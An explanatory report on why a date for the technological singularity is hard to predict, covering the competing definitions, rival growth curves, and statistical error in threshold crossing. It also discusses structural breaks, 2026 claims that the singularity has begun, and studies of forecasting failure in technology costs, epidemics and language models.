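# Why the date of a technological singularity is hard to predict when growth is irregular

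## What a singularity forecast puts a date on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event, or period, in which technological progress becomes so fast that human life can no longer go on as before. In most versions, artificial intelligence is the cause. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop giving a sensible answer. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". Many writers have since predicted a date for the singularity, usually by fitting a curve to the past growth of something such as world population, economic output or computing power, and extending the curve.

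Most people have an exponential curve in mind, but nothing in an exponential singles out a date. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every unit of time. That proportion is its growth rate, g, and the curve is x = e^(gt) if the quantity starts at 1. Its doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, so growth at 10% a year doubles the quantity about every seven years. After each doubling time, the curve repeats with every value twice as large, so no moment on it is special. Thescale of the axis determines where a chart of the curve seems to bend and growth appears to "take off". The curve also has a finite value at every date, however distant. To get a date, a forecaster therefore has to add something to the exponential or use a different curve.

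### What people have meant by the word

The most common addition is a level that somebody considers important, such as human intelligence. A threshold date is when the growing quantity crosses that level. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the classic threshold in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Because the explosion comes after the threshold, the threshold's date depends on the earlier growth, which may be quite ordinary.

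Machine intelligence need not grow exponentially to overtake human intelligence. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays at a constant X and machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + bt. The lines cross at t = (X − a)/b. The crossing may still come as a surprise, because people are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own. Decades of steady progress can therefore go largely unnoticed until machines pass through the narrow human range.

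The futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 is also a threshold date, the year in which newly produced computing would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. This threshold is far higher than Good's. Kurzweil also expected people to transcend the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers, according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a survey of the subject for Fortune.

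Some growth equations, unlike the exponential, reach infinity at a finite time, called the blow-up date and written t*. The fitted curve determines this date without anyone having to choose a threshold level. But t* is a property of the model. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail at or before t*.

A singularity can also mean the point past which prediction fails. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay made the term popular, meant a moment after which people would have to discard their models of the world because different rules would apply. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* compares this with a black hole, where the equations of relativity break down and no outside observer can see what happens. Such a point is hard to date because an observer with better models would put it later. Vinge got around this by dating the arrival of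 greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected to make the future unpredictable.

Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and notes that many writers, including Vinge, mix several. The table below lists them. The right-hand column is inferred from his descriptions, since he does not assign dates to the meanings.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What a date would mark |
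| --- | --- |
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster technological growth | Nothing in particular, unless the forecaster adds a level |
| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | The start of the loop, if it has one |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make still smarter ones | The start of the loop, or its fastest stretch |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The first system above the human level |
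| Prediction horizon | The limit of present knowledge |
| Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation | The changeover, possibly a long one |
| Complexity disaster: rising interconnection brings rising instability | The crisis |
| Inflection point of a logistic curve | The moment at which growth stops speeding up |
| Infinite progress | The blow-up date |

Sandberg groups most usage under accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He adds that hardly anyone believes in literal infinite progress, though critics often assume that this is the claim and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Unlike the other meanings, the inflection-point definition places the singularity where acceleration ends. Two people who agree on all the data and the future course of the curve could therefore give dates decades apart if only one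 of them uses this definition. Writers also disagree about whether the singularity is an event or a process. If it is a process, a date might refer to its beginning, middle or end.

### Four curves that start out alike

Forecasters mostly choose among four shapes of growth. In the versions below, each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at about 10% a year.

The exponential keeps that rate for ever: x = e^(0.1t).

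In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, here by 2% a year, which gives x = exp[5(e^(0.02t) − 1)]. Kurzweil argues that computing grows in roughly this way because more resources go into improving computers as they become more cost-effective.

Hyperbolic growth arises when the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity, as in dx/dt = 0.1x^(1+ε) with ε above 0. If ε = 0.2 and x starts at 1, the solution is x = (1 − t/50)^(−5), which reaches infinity in year 50. If the exponent 1 + ε is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is even slightly above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date.

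In logistic growth, the growth rate shrinks as the quantity approaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the curve is x = 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.1t)). It looks exponential at first, reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling around year 46, and then flattens, forming an S-curve.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
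| 5 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.05 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 61.0 | 97.7 | 16.9 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 458 | 3,125 | 35.5 |
| 50 | 148 | 5,385 | infinite | 60.0 |

After five years the highest value is less than 4% above the lowest, and anyone whose measurements carry an error of 5% would be unable to say which curve they were on. After ten years a careful observer could probably tell that growth was speeding up, if it was. But the double-exponential and the hyperbolic still differ by less than 1%, and the exponential and the logistic by less than 2%. Now suppose that the singularity means reaching 1,000. The hyperbolic curve gets there in year 37, the double-exponential in year 43 and the exponential in year 69. The logistic never does. (These parameters are convenient ones, chosen so that the curves start together. Real forecasters adjust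 the parameters to fit the data, which tends to make the rival curves agree more closely over the past.)

Some economists rule out the hyperbolic case because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, since a model can describe present growth accurately and stop applying later. He quotes work by the physicist Didier Sornette and a co-author, who treat an infinity in a model as a sign of a coming change of regime. On that reading, t* is roughly when growth must change, but it doesn't show what the change will be. Unending exponential growth also faces a physical limit, at least where it needs material resources. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually exceeds that.

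A forecaster who uses the exponential to predict "year 69" has made a point forecast, a single date with no statement of how far off it may be. A prediction interval is a range of dates that should contain the event with a stated probability, such as 90%. In 1993 Vinge gave a range without a probability when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Even a prediction interval can mislead if it allows only for error in the growth rate of one curve, because it leaves out model uncertainty, or doubt about which curve is right. In the example, changing the curve moved the date by more than thirty years, and with the logistic curve there was no date at all.

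### What "inconsistent" growth can mean

People who say that exponential growth has been inconsistent may mean any of four things, and each makes a predicted date less reliable in a different way. At a steady 10% a year, a quantity that still has to grow a hundredfold will take 46 years.

If the growth rate alternates between 5% one year and 15% the next, the quantity reaches a given level at almost exactly the same time as it would with steady 10% growth, because the good and bad years cancel. Real fluctuations cancel only in part. The remaining variation makes the date uncertain in both directions without moving it much either way, so the forecast needs a wider interval.

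A structural break, which changes the growth rate permanently, makes the date harder to predict than a fluctuation does. If the rate drops permanently to 8%, the wait becomes 58 years, and if it rises permanently to 12%, the wait becomes 38. The error is proportional to the distance still to go. A longer record doesn't help, because the years before the break reflect a process that no longer operates. Soon after it happens, a break also looks exactly like a fluctuation.

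The growth rate may also rise year after year. An exponential fitted to such data gives a date that is always too late. Correcting this means extrapolating the acceleration as well, which makes the date depend on how fast the growth rate is changing. That is much harder to measure than the growth rate, and a small error in it can also turn a curve without a blow-up date into a curve with one.

Finally, growth may level off. The exponential then gives a date that is too early, and if the ceiling is below the threshold, growth never reaches it. The leveling off is hard to predict from the early data, as the logistic column shows.

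### The claim that it has already begun

Forecasting a date for the singularity assumes that people would recognise it when it came, and statements made in 2026 have put that in doubt. In January Elon Musk wrote on X that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the podcast Relentless, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok that there was now convincing evidence of its beginning. "The singularity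 is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity in the singularity's "foothills".

These people may not mean the same thing by "singularity". In his newsletter *Import AI 480*, Clark defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of the results. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes the same lecture as a warning about AI development outpacing human control, which is a different condition. ABC News takes Altman's claim to mean the arrival of AI that can improve itself, which is closer to Good's definition.

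Some evidence supports Clark's definition. He cites a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence that took less than three full days to prove a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008. A computer checked every step of the proof. Kahn adds the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October, which mathematicians may need months or even years to work through. Parts of mathematics therefore have a backlog of results that people have yet to understand. It is much less clear whether this is true of science as a whole, and nobody has a measure of how fast humans understand discoveries to compare with how fast discoveries are made.

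The Collisons name the most exact date and support it with figures. Company formations through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled in 2026, new sign-ups rose 50% from the year before, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures are good evidence that a growth rate has changed, but it's too early to tell whether the change will last. They also have little to do with machines more intelligent than people. In their letter, the Collisons call the term singularity "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

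Altman said on the same podcast that AI has been advancing along an exponential curve and that no single moment stands out as the tipping point. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports the remark and recalls his June 2025 essay, in which he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". If there is no tipping point, a forecast of when the singularity would start can't have been early or late.

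Others reject the claim, or the whole idea. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation and invention, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider. Several researchers object that today's models still depend on humans for objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods, according to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026). That objection is strong against a claim about runaway self-improvement but much weaker against Clark's definition, under which human-directed systems could produce more than humans can absorb. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, goes further, arguing that a singularity cannot happen at all and that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential.

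In the same year, informed people have held that the singularity has started, that it lies some way ahead and that it is impossible. More data would not settle the matter while they disagree about what the word means, and a predicted date cannot be scored until someone has defined the event. Some related questions are easier to score. In July, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence by the end of the year at 11%, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. Anyone will be able to check in January whether OpenAI made the announcement. That won't establish whether the company has built the technology, because it could announce it without having built it, or build it and say nothing.

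## Estimating when a threshold is crossed if the growth rate varies

Suppose a forecaster has got past the problem of definition by choosing something measurable, such as computing power, and a level that it has to reach. If growth continues at its present rate, g, a quantity that stands at X0 today will stand at X0·e^(gT) after T years. Setting this equal to the threshold, X*, and taking logarithms gives

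T = ln(X*/X0) / g

The numerator is the remaining distance to the threshold on a logarithmic scale, and g is the speed. Counting in doublings gives the same result and is easier to do mentally. A quantity that must grow 1,024-fold needs ten doublings, so if it doubles once a year, it reaches the threshold in ten years. Most of the examples below use these numbers.

### Errors in the rate and errors in the threshold

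Since T is a distance divided by a rate, a small error in the rate changes the wait by about the same proportion. If growth is 1% slower than assumed, the wait is about 1% longer. When the error is larger, slower growth delays the date by more than equally faster growth brings it forward. With ten doublings to go at an assumed rate of one a year, a rate 25% higher moves the date from year 10 to year 8, and a rate 25% lower moves it to year 13.3. A rate 50% higher moves it to year 6.7, and a rate 50% lower to year 20. The wait grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, but no amount of extra growth can bring the date forward by more than ten years.

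If a forecaster is equally unsure in both directions about the growth rate, the interval for the crossing date should therefore extend further on the late side. The average date is also later than the central estimate. For a central estimate of 10 years, the average wait is 10.7 years if the true rate is equally likely to be 25% higher or 25% lower than estimated. If the doubling time is what might be 25% longer or shorter, the waits are 7.5 and 12.5 years, and the interval is symmetric. The longer late tail is the usual case, though, because people usually estimate a growth rate by averaging yearly changes in the logarithm of the growing quantity, and the error in that average is roughly symmetric in the rate.

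An error in the threshold changes how much growth is needed but not the growth rate. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the quantity needs another 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years at one doubling a year, or 8.3 years if each doubling takes 2.5 years. This delay is the same however far away the threshold is, whereas the delay from an error in the rate grows with the distance. With ten doublings to go at a predicted rate of one a year, a tenfold error in the threshold and a 25% shortfall in the rate each delay the crossing by 3.3 years. With thirty doublings to go (a billionfold increase), the shortfall delays it by ten years, while the threshold error still delays it by 3.3. So a forecaster who can't say within a factor of ten how much computing would match a human brain may still have a usable date if growth is fast and the rate is well known.

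### Good years and bad years

The standard model of a growth rate that fluctuates from year to year is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the quantity rises by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the volatility. The drift replaces g. Each shock permanently changes the level, so after a bad year the quantity grows from a lower starting point.

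The crossing date is now random too. If a is the logarithmic distance to the threshold, the wait has mean a/μ and variance aσ²/μ³, at least when growth is treated as continuous. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) states the result for a volatility of one, and rescaling gives the general version. A rougher argument gives the same variance. The logarithm of the quantity takes about a/μ years to reach the threshold, and over that time the shocks give it a spread of σ√(a/μ). Dividing by the speed μ converts this to a spread in time, whose square is aσ²/μ³.

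For ten doublings at an average of one a year, a is 6.93 and μ is 0.693. If σ is 0.3, growth is so uneven that in about a third of all years the quantity grows by less than 48% or by more than 170%. Yet the standard deviation of the crossing date is only about 1.4 years. The crossing date follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with 90% of crossings between years 7.9 and 12.4. The late tail is somewhat longer than the early one, consistent with the skewness formula in *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper in which the same distribution appears.

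Shocks of this kind matter less relative to the wait when the threshold is further off. With forty doublings to go, the standard deviation of the crossing date is 2.7 years, which is twice the figure for ten doublings, even though the wait is four times as long.

It is harder to estimate when a threshold will be crossed if growth comes in bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to track the best available electronic components, and looked closely at 29 capabilities such as memory speed. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the frontier improved at least 1.26-fold. Most episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that opened with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average, though this overstates how bursty growth is in general because each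 window was chosen to start with a large gain. Forecasts of the next advance that used information about competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale were no better than forecasts based on the frontier's history alone.

Suppose a quantity grows only in bursts, quadrupling at random times that are two years apart on average. It still doubles once a year in the long run, and ten doublings still take ten years on average. But those ten doublings now require five bursts, and the time until the fifth has a standard deviation of about 4.5 years.

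### Estimating the rate from a short record

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the drift, which has so far been treated as known. The average of m yearly growth rates has a standard error of σ/√m. With six years of growth and σ = 0.3, that is 0.12, or about 18% of the drift, which gives the ten-year date a standard error of about 1.8 years. This is larger than the error from future shocks. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, giving a combined standard deviation of about 2.2 years.

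The table repeats the calculation for other distances, always with six years of growth data and a true average of one doubling a year. The figures are approximate standard deviations of the crossing date, in years.

| Doublings to go | From future shocks | From misjudging the rate | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

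The error from future shocks grows with the square root of how far ahead the forecast reaches, while the error from misjudging the growth rate grows in direct proportion to it. The two errors are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, which is six years here. Beyond that, the error from the misjudged rate is larger.

Halving the error in the estimated growth rate takes four times as many years of data. The average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last readings, because the readings in between cancel out. An unusual value at either end therefore skews the forecast, and a forecaster who chooses a low point to start the record will get a rate that is too high.

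If the data can't rule out a drift of zero, the average crossing date isn't meaningful. A random walk without drift will eventually reach any threshold, but *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) shows that its crossing time has infinite mean and variance. A forecaster can still give a median date or the chance of a crossing by a certain year. This problem doesn't affect the ten-doubling example, whose drift is more than five standard errors above zero, but it often affects technologies that improve by 2% or 3% a year.

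All of this assumes that the drift is unknown but constant. If a structural break changes the drift, the error can grow faster than in the table.

### Why a trend line looks too certain

Many forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time, rather than using a random walk, and read off the date at which the line meets the threshold. The two methods may give much the same central date, but they rest on different assumptions about what happens after a bad year.

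Suppose a quantity finishes this year half a doubling below its trend line. Under the trend-line model, the shortfall is temporary. Next year's value will scatter around the old line, so the predicted date hardly moves. Under the random-walk model, the shortfall is permanent, and the predicted date slips by half a year. Under the trend-line model, then, the quantity catches up after every setback and falls back after every spurt. That would be right if the deviations were only measurement errors, but it is less plausible when the cause is a delayed factory or a cancelled research programme.

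Shocks don't build up in the trend-line model, so a forecast for twenty years ahead has the same margin of error as one for next year, apart from some uncertainty about where the line lies. If seven yearly readings have growth rates that average one doubling a year and scatter by 0.3, treating them as noise around a line gives a 95% range of about 1.6 years either side of the ten-year date, while treating the same readings as a random walk gives about 4.4 years.

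The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* recommends the random walk, especially for distant dates, because fitting a fixed line means assuming that the slope will never change. Using a random walk with constant drift still means assuming that the average slope won't change, so its intervals can also be too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives a more general reason for false precision. Models tend to fit the data used to build them better than they forecast new data, so an interval based on the quality of the fit will be too narrow.

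Statistical tests for choosing between the two models need long series, and most technologies have only 15 or 20 yearly readings. The alternative is to check which model would have forecast better.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond carried out such a test at the University of Oxford and reported it in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They began with cost records for 66 technologies, which they chose mainly because the records were available. Most came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The technologies included transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, milk, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement and kept 53.

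Their method was hindcasting. They put themselves in some past year, ignored everything that happened later, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast the cost in each following year. Then they moved on a year and did it again. For horizons of up to twenty years this produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. To pool technologies as different as beer and transistors, they divided each error by the technology's own estimated volatility. If costs follow a random walk with drift, the expected square of this scaled error is

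Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used. The τ in the bracket comes from shocks piling up, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the volatility as well. It equals 2 when m is 5 and approaches 1 in long records. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 14 times the estimated yearly volatility with five changes and about 7 times with sixteen. The bracket also contains the calculation from the previous pages: with τ = 10 and m = 6 it equals 26.7, and multiplying by σ², taking the square root and dividing by the drift gives the same 2.2 years.

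The errors grew with the horizon almost as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were on average about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad. They added a parameter for it, θ, which would be zero if the shocks were independent, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors across all twenty horizons. With that value, the errors of all the technologies fell close to a single bell-shaped curve with slightly fat tails. The same correction raises the standard deviation in the ten-doubling example from 2.2 years to 2.9.

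Forecasts improved with longer records, up to the sixteen yearly changes that could be tested properly. The improvement was about what a constant drift for each technology would produce, which is evidence against the view that rates shift so often that old data is useless. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias wasn't significant for forecasts up to eleven years ahead, and fewer technologies had records long enough to test it beyond that.

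Some caution is needed because Farmer and Lafond chose the value of θ to fit the errors. The values estimated from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which is inconsistent with the pooled errors. They also used each complete record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. The 13 technologies they left out included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive over the period but which an investor in 1970 might well have included.

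Their figures for individual technologies show how much the reliability of a date varies, depending mostly on the size of the volatility relative to the drift. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms, with a volatility of 0.24. Solar module costs fell by 0.10 a year, with a volatility of 0.15. Assuming independent shocks, the formulas above give 4.6 years for a tenfold fall in transistor costs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 years. For solar modules they give 23 years with a standard deviation of 9.4, although both records cover well over thirty years.

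Farmer and Lafond estimated when solar modules would become as cheap as a hypothetical rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost did not fall on average. Solar would take ln 3/0.10, or about 11 years, to catch up, which gives 2024. Although this target is close and the trend is unusually well documented, the chance in their model that solar is cheaper is only about 10% in 2018 and no more than 78% in 2033, if the rival's cost is perfectly fixed.

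### The case for extrapolating anyway

Farmer and Lafond's data contains several clear breaks in trend, so their measured errors already include the effect of the breaks that people who distrust extrapolation often warn about. Such breaks, they write, are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". They used no knowledge of factories, materials or policy. Five yearly changes in cost were enough for a forecast whose errors were large but had a predictable size, and this worked for technologies that have almost nothing else in common.

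Extrapolation should also be judged against other forecasting methods, some of which have done badly. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that the large energy and climate models used in policy work substantially overestimated the future cost of renewables, including solar power, while simple extrapolations did quite well. Baumgärtner and Farmer still use the 2015 method to estimate the errors in their forecasts, and they report that actual renewable costs have typically fallen within its 95% intervals.

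That is a success, though Farmer helped to devise the method and the intervals are wide. The 2015 forecast for solar modules gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. A method can pass this sort of test without predicting a precise date. The forecasts also covered fairly small changes. If a technology gets 5% to 10% cheaper each year, its cost halves between one and a half and three times in twenty years, while many forecasts of a singularity depend on far more doublings.

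Agreement between two extrapolation methods supports a forecast less than it seems to. The main alternative to a trend over time is Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total amount ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also show how a total can hide a change that is already under way in its parts. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, haven't fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Extrapolating the past fall in the total cost would give a date for reaching $30, but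 on their forecast the cost never falls that far. The amount of solar and wind power that countries install has been growing exponentially. At present rates the two would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the growth must slow before then.

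## When growth levels off or moves to a new rate

A forecast that allows for year-to-year variation in growth can still be badly wrong if the average rate changes permanently. The quantity in the earlier examples had ten doublings to go at an average of one a year, and six years of growth data behind it. The standard deviation of its crossing date was 2.2 years. If the average rate halves after three years, the remaining seven doublings take two years each, and the quantity reaches the threshold in year 17. The original forecast gave about a 2% chance of a wait that long. The six years of data could not have raised that figure, because they all came from before the rate changed.

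The forecaster would also be slow to notice. With growth this uneven, about one year in eight is as bad as a typical year at the new rate even when no break has happened. By the time of the break the forecaster has nine years of growth at the old rate, and it takes about five more years for the difference between the old and new averages to reach two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out chance. That is year 8, only two years before the date first predicted. (It would take longer still if the forecaster didn't know where to split the record.)

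### Why forecasts fail after a break

Economists have studied this problem for decades because their own forecasts have suffered from it. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) lists British examples that forecasters missed, such as the stagflation of the 1970s and the depth of the early 1990s recession. It defines forecast failure as forecasts that are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's past fit. Forecasts of a volatile series can be poor without failing in this sense, as long as the forecaster expected large errors.

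Clements and Hendry mainly blame forecast failure on location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average around which a variable moves. Other changes can be much larger and do little harm. In one simulation, they took two variables that each depend on both variables' previous values, and changed all the intercepts and feedback parameters by between 30 and 100 times the standard deviation of the errors, while keeping the long-run averages the same. The series looked almost identical to one with no change. When they moved only the averages, by three standard deviations, the series changed drastically. The average growth rate is the average that matters for predicting a threshold date.

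Allowing for occasional very large shocks does not account for location shifts, because a shift lasts. The year after a freak bad year will probably be normal, whereas the year after a shift to a worse level will probably be bad too. Forecast errors after a shift therefore keep the same sign and accumulate.

A model that fits the past well has no particular advantage when growth shifts to a new rate. Most economic models pull their forecasts back towards a built-in average, so after a shift they keep predicting a return to conditions that no longer exist. Clements and Hendry attribute the long record of elaborate models forecasting worse than naive methods to location shifts. One such naive method is a random walk, which starts each forecast from the latest value, but this helps only after the break, when the forecaster can update. A random walk with drift also needs an estimate of the growth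 rate, and if that estimate is a five-year average, it will include data from before the shift for five years.

The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured on 53 technologies include the effect of past breaks, so they help in setting the width of an interval. But they can't be used to predict when a particular series will next break or in which direction, and they are less useful for the world economy because there are no other world economies to compare it with.

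### A ceiling that early data cannot reveal

Logistic growth is a break spread over many years. The growth rate at any moment is

g = g₀(1 − x/K)

where g₀ is the rate when the quantity is very small and K is the ceiling. The ceiling affects the early data only through the small term x/K. When the quantity has reached 5% of its ceiling, growth has slowed by a twentieth, say from 10% a year to 9.5%. To estimate the ceiling at that point, a forecaster has to detect half a percentage point of slowing in a series whose growth may vary by several points from year to year.

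The table uses the logistic curve from the start of the report, which has a ceiling of 100 and starts at 1 with g₀ at 10%. A forecaster takes a reading every five years from year 0 to year 30, when the quantity is 17 and the inflection point is sixteen years away. The other rows show curves with different ceilings, each with the starting value and growth rate that best match those seven readings.

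| Ceiling | Fitted g₀ | Largest misfit up to year 30 | Value in year 60 | Year it reaches 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10.6% | 4% | 46 | never |
| 100 (true) | 10.0% | none | 80 | 60 |
| 200 | 9.7% | 2% | 127 | 50 |
| None (exponential) | 9.5% | 4% | 298 | 46 |

If each reading has an error of 5%, these seven readings can't reliably distinguish any of the four curves from the others, because small changes in the growth rate offset large differences in the ceiling over the period with data. Yet the forecasts for year 60 differ by a factor of more than six, and the forecast date for reaching 80 ranges from year 46 to never.

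The ambiguity clears up once growth has visibly passed its turning point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size settled down when the data extended slightly beyond that point. That may be too late to help much in predicting whether growth will reach a threshold before it levels off.

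### Spain in March 2020

Epidemics are a good test because they grow exponentially, turn within weeks and leave daily records. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's first wave of COVID-19 using data up to 29 March, about three weeks before the peak. They knew when the break had begun, since schools closed on 11 March and a strict lockdown followed three days later. But they still had to work out whether the lockdown would make the epidemic shrink or only grow more slowly.

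In their model, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. The number of infected people falls only if enough people stay confined. If b is the infection rate and d the rate at which infected people recover or die, the peak comes

t = ln[bq / (d(p + q) − bp)] / (p + q)

days after confinement begins. The formula gives a date only if d(p + q) is greater than bp. Near the point where the two are equal, a tiny change in p has an enormous effect. Using typical values from the Spanish fit (b = 0.425, d = 0.021 and q = 0.062 a day), the peak comes after 62 days if p is 0.2% a day and after 87 days if p is 0.3%. If p is above about 0.32%, lockdown never produces a peak, and the epidemic keeps growing until it runs short of people to infect.

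The model fitted the data well, but its 95% range ran from the epidemic flattening to it continuing to grow exponentially. Castro and colleagues put the chance of a peak at 26%. Growth had already begun to slow, but it slows in both cases, so the slowing wasn't evidence that the epidemic would stop.

Spain did reach a peak around 18 April. This doesn't show that 26% was wrong, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The forecast applied only if Spain kept its existing measures. Technological forecasts have the same difficulty, since companies and governments can deliberately change the growth rate, sometimes in response to a forecast.

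Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated noise-free data from a version of the model in which lockdown fails, and fitting the growth phase still left a 3% chance that lockdown would succeed. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range of predictions either. Even with three weeks of real data from after the peak, their estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 confirmed cases spanned about three months.

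### Better at seeing the trend, worse at forecasting

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that more capable models were worse at forecasting series whose growth levels off or moves to a new rate. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

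In the main controlled experiment, each model saw the first 60 steps of each of 50 simulated epidemics as a list of unlabelled numbers. It then forecast values up to 210 steps ahead, by which time a public health intervention had made cases peak and fall. For each forecast, the model gave five values, ranging from its 10th percentile (an estimated 10% chance that the outcome would be lower) to its 90th.

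Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. The score rises as the forecast puts more probability further from the outcome, so an upper estimate that is far too high raises the score.

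More capable models usually made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control experiment, where the series grew along a straight line and had the same kind of downward jump, the correlation was +0.61. The worse forecasts therefore came from the combination of fast growth and a change of regime. More capable models detected the exponential growth better and raised their upper estimates to follow it, but they didn't lower their lower estimates much. When the regime changed, the upper estimates were far too high.

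The result held up on real data. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 in 60 countries, −0.67 for American house prices before the crash, and −0.59 for twelve episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases knowing that the trend had broken, so we can't tell from them how often the problem would arise in practice. Their measles data is better in this respect because its 1,339 seasons, from individual states before the vaccine, weren't selected for severity. There the correlation went from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at twenty weeks. They found no reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

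Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it evidently gave that possibility little weight. It followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

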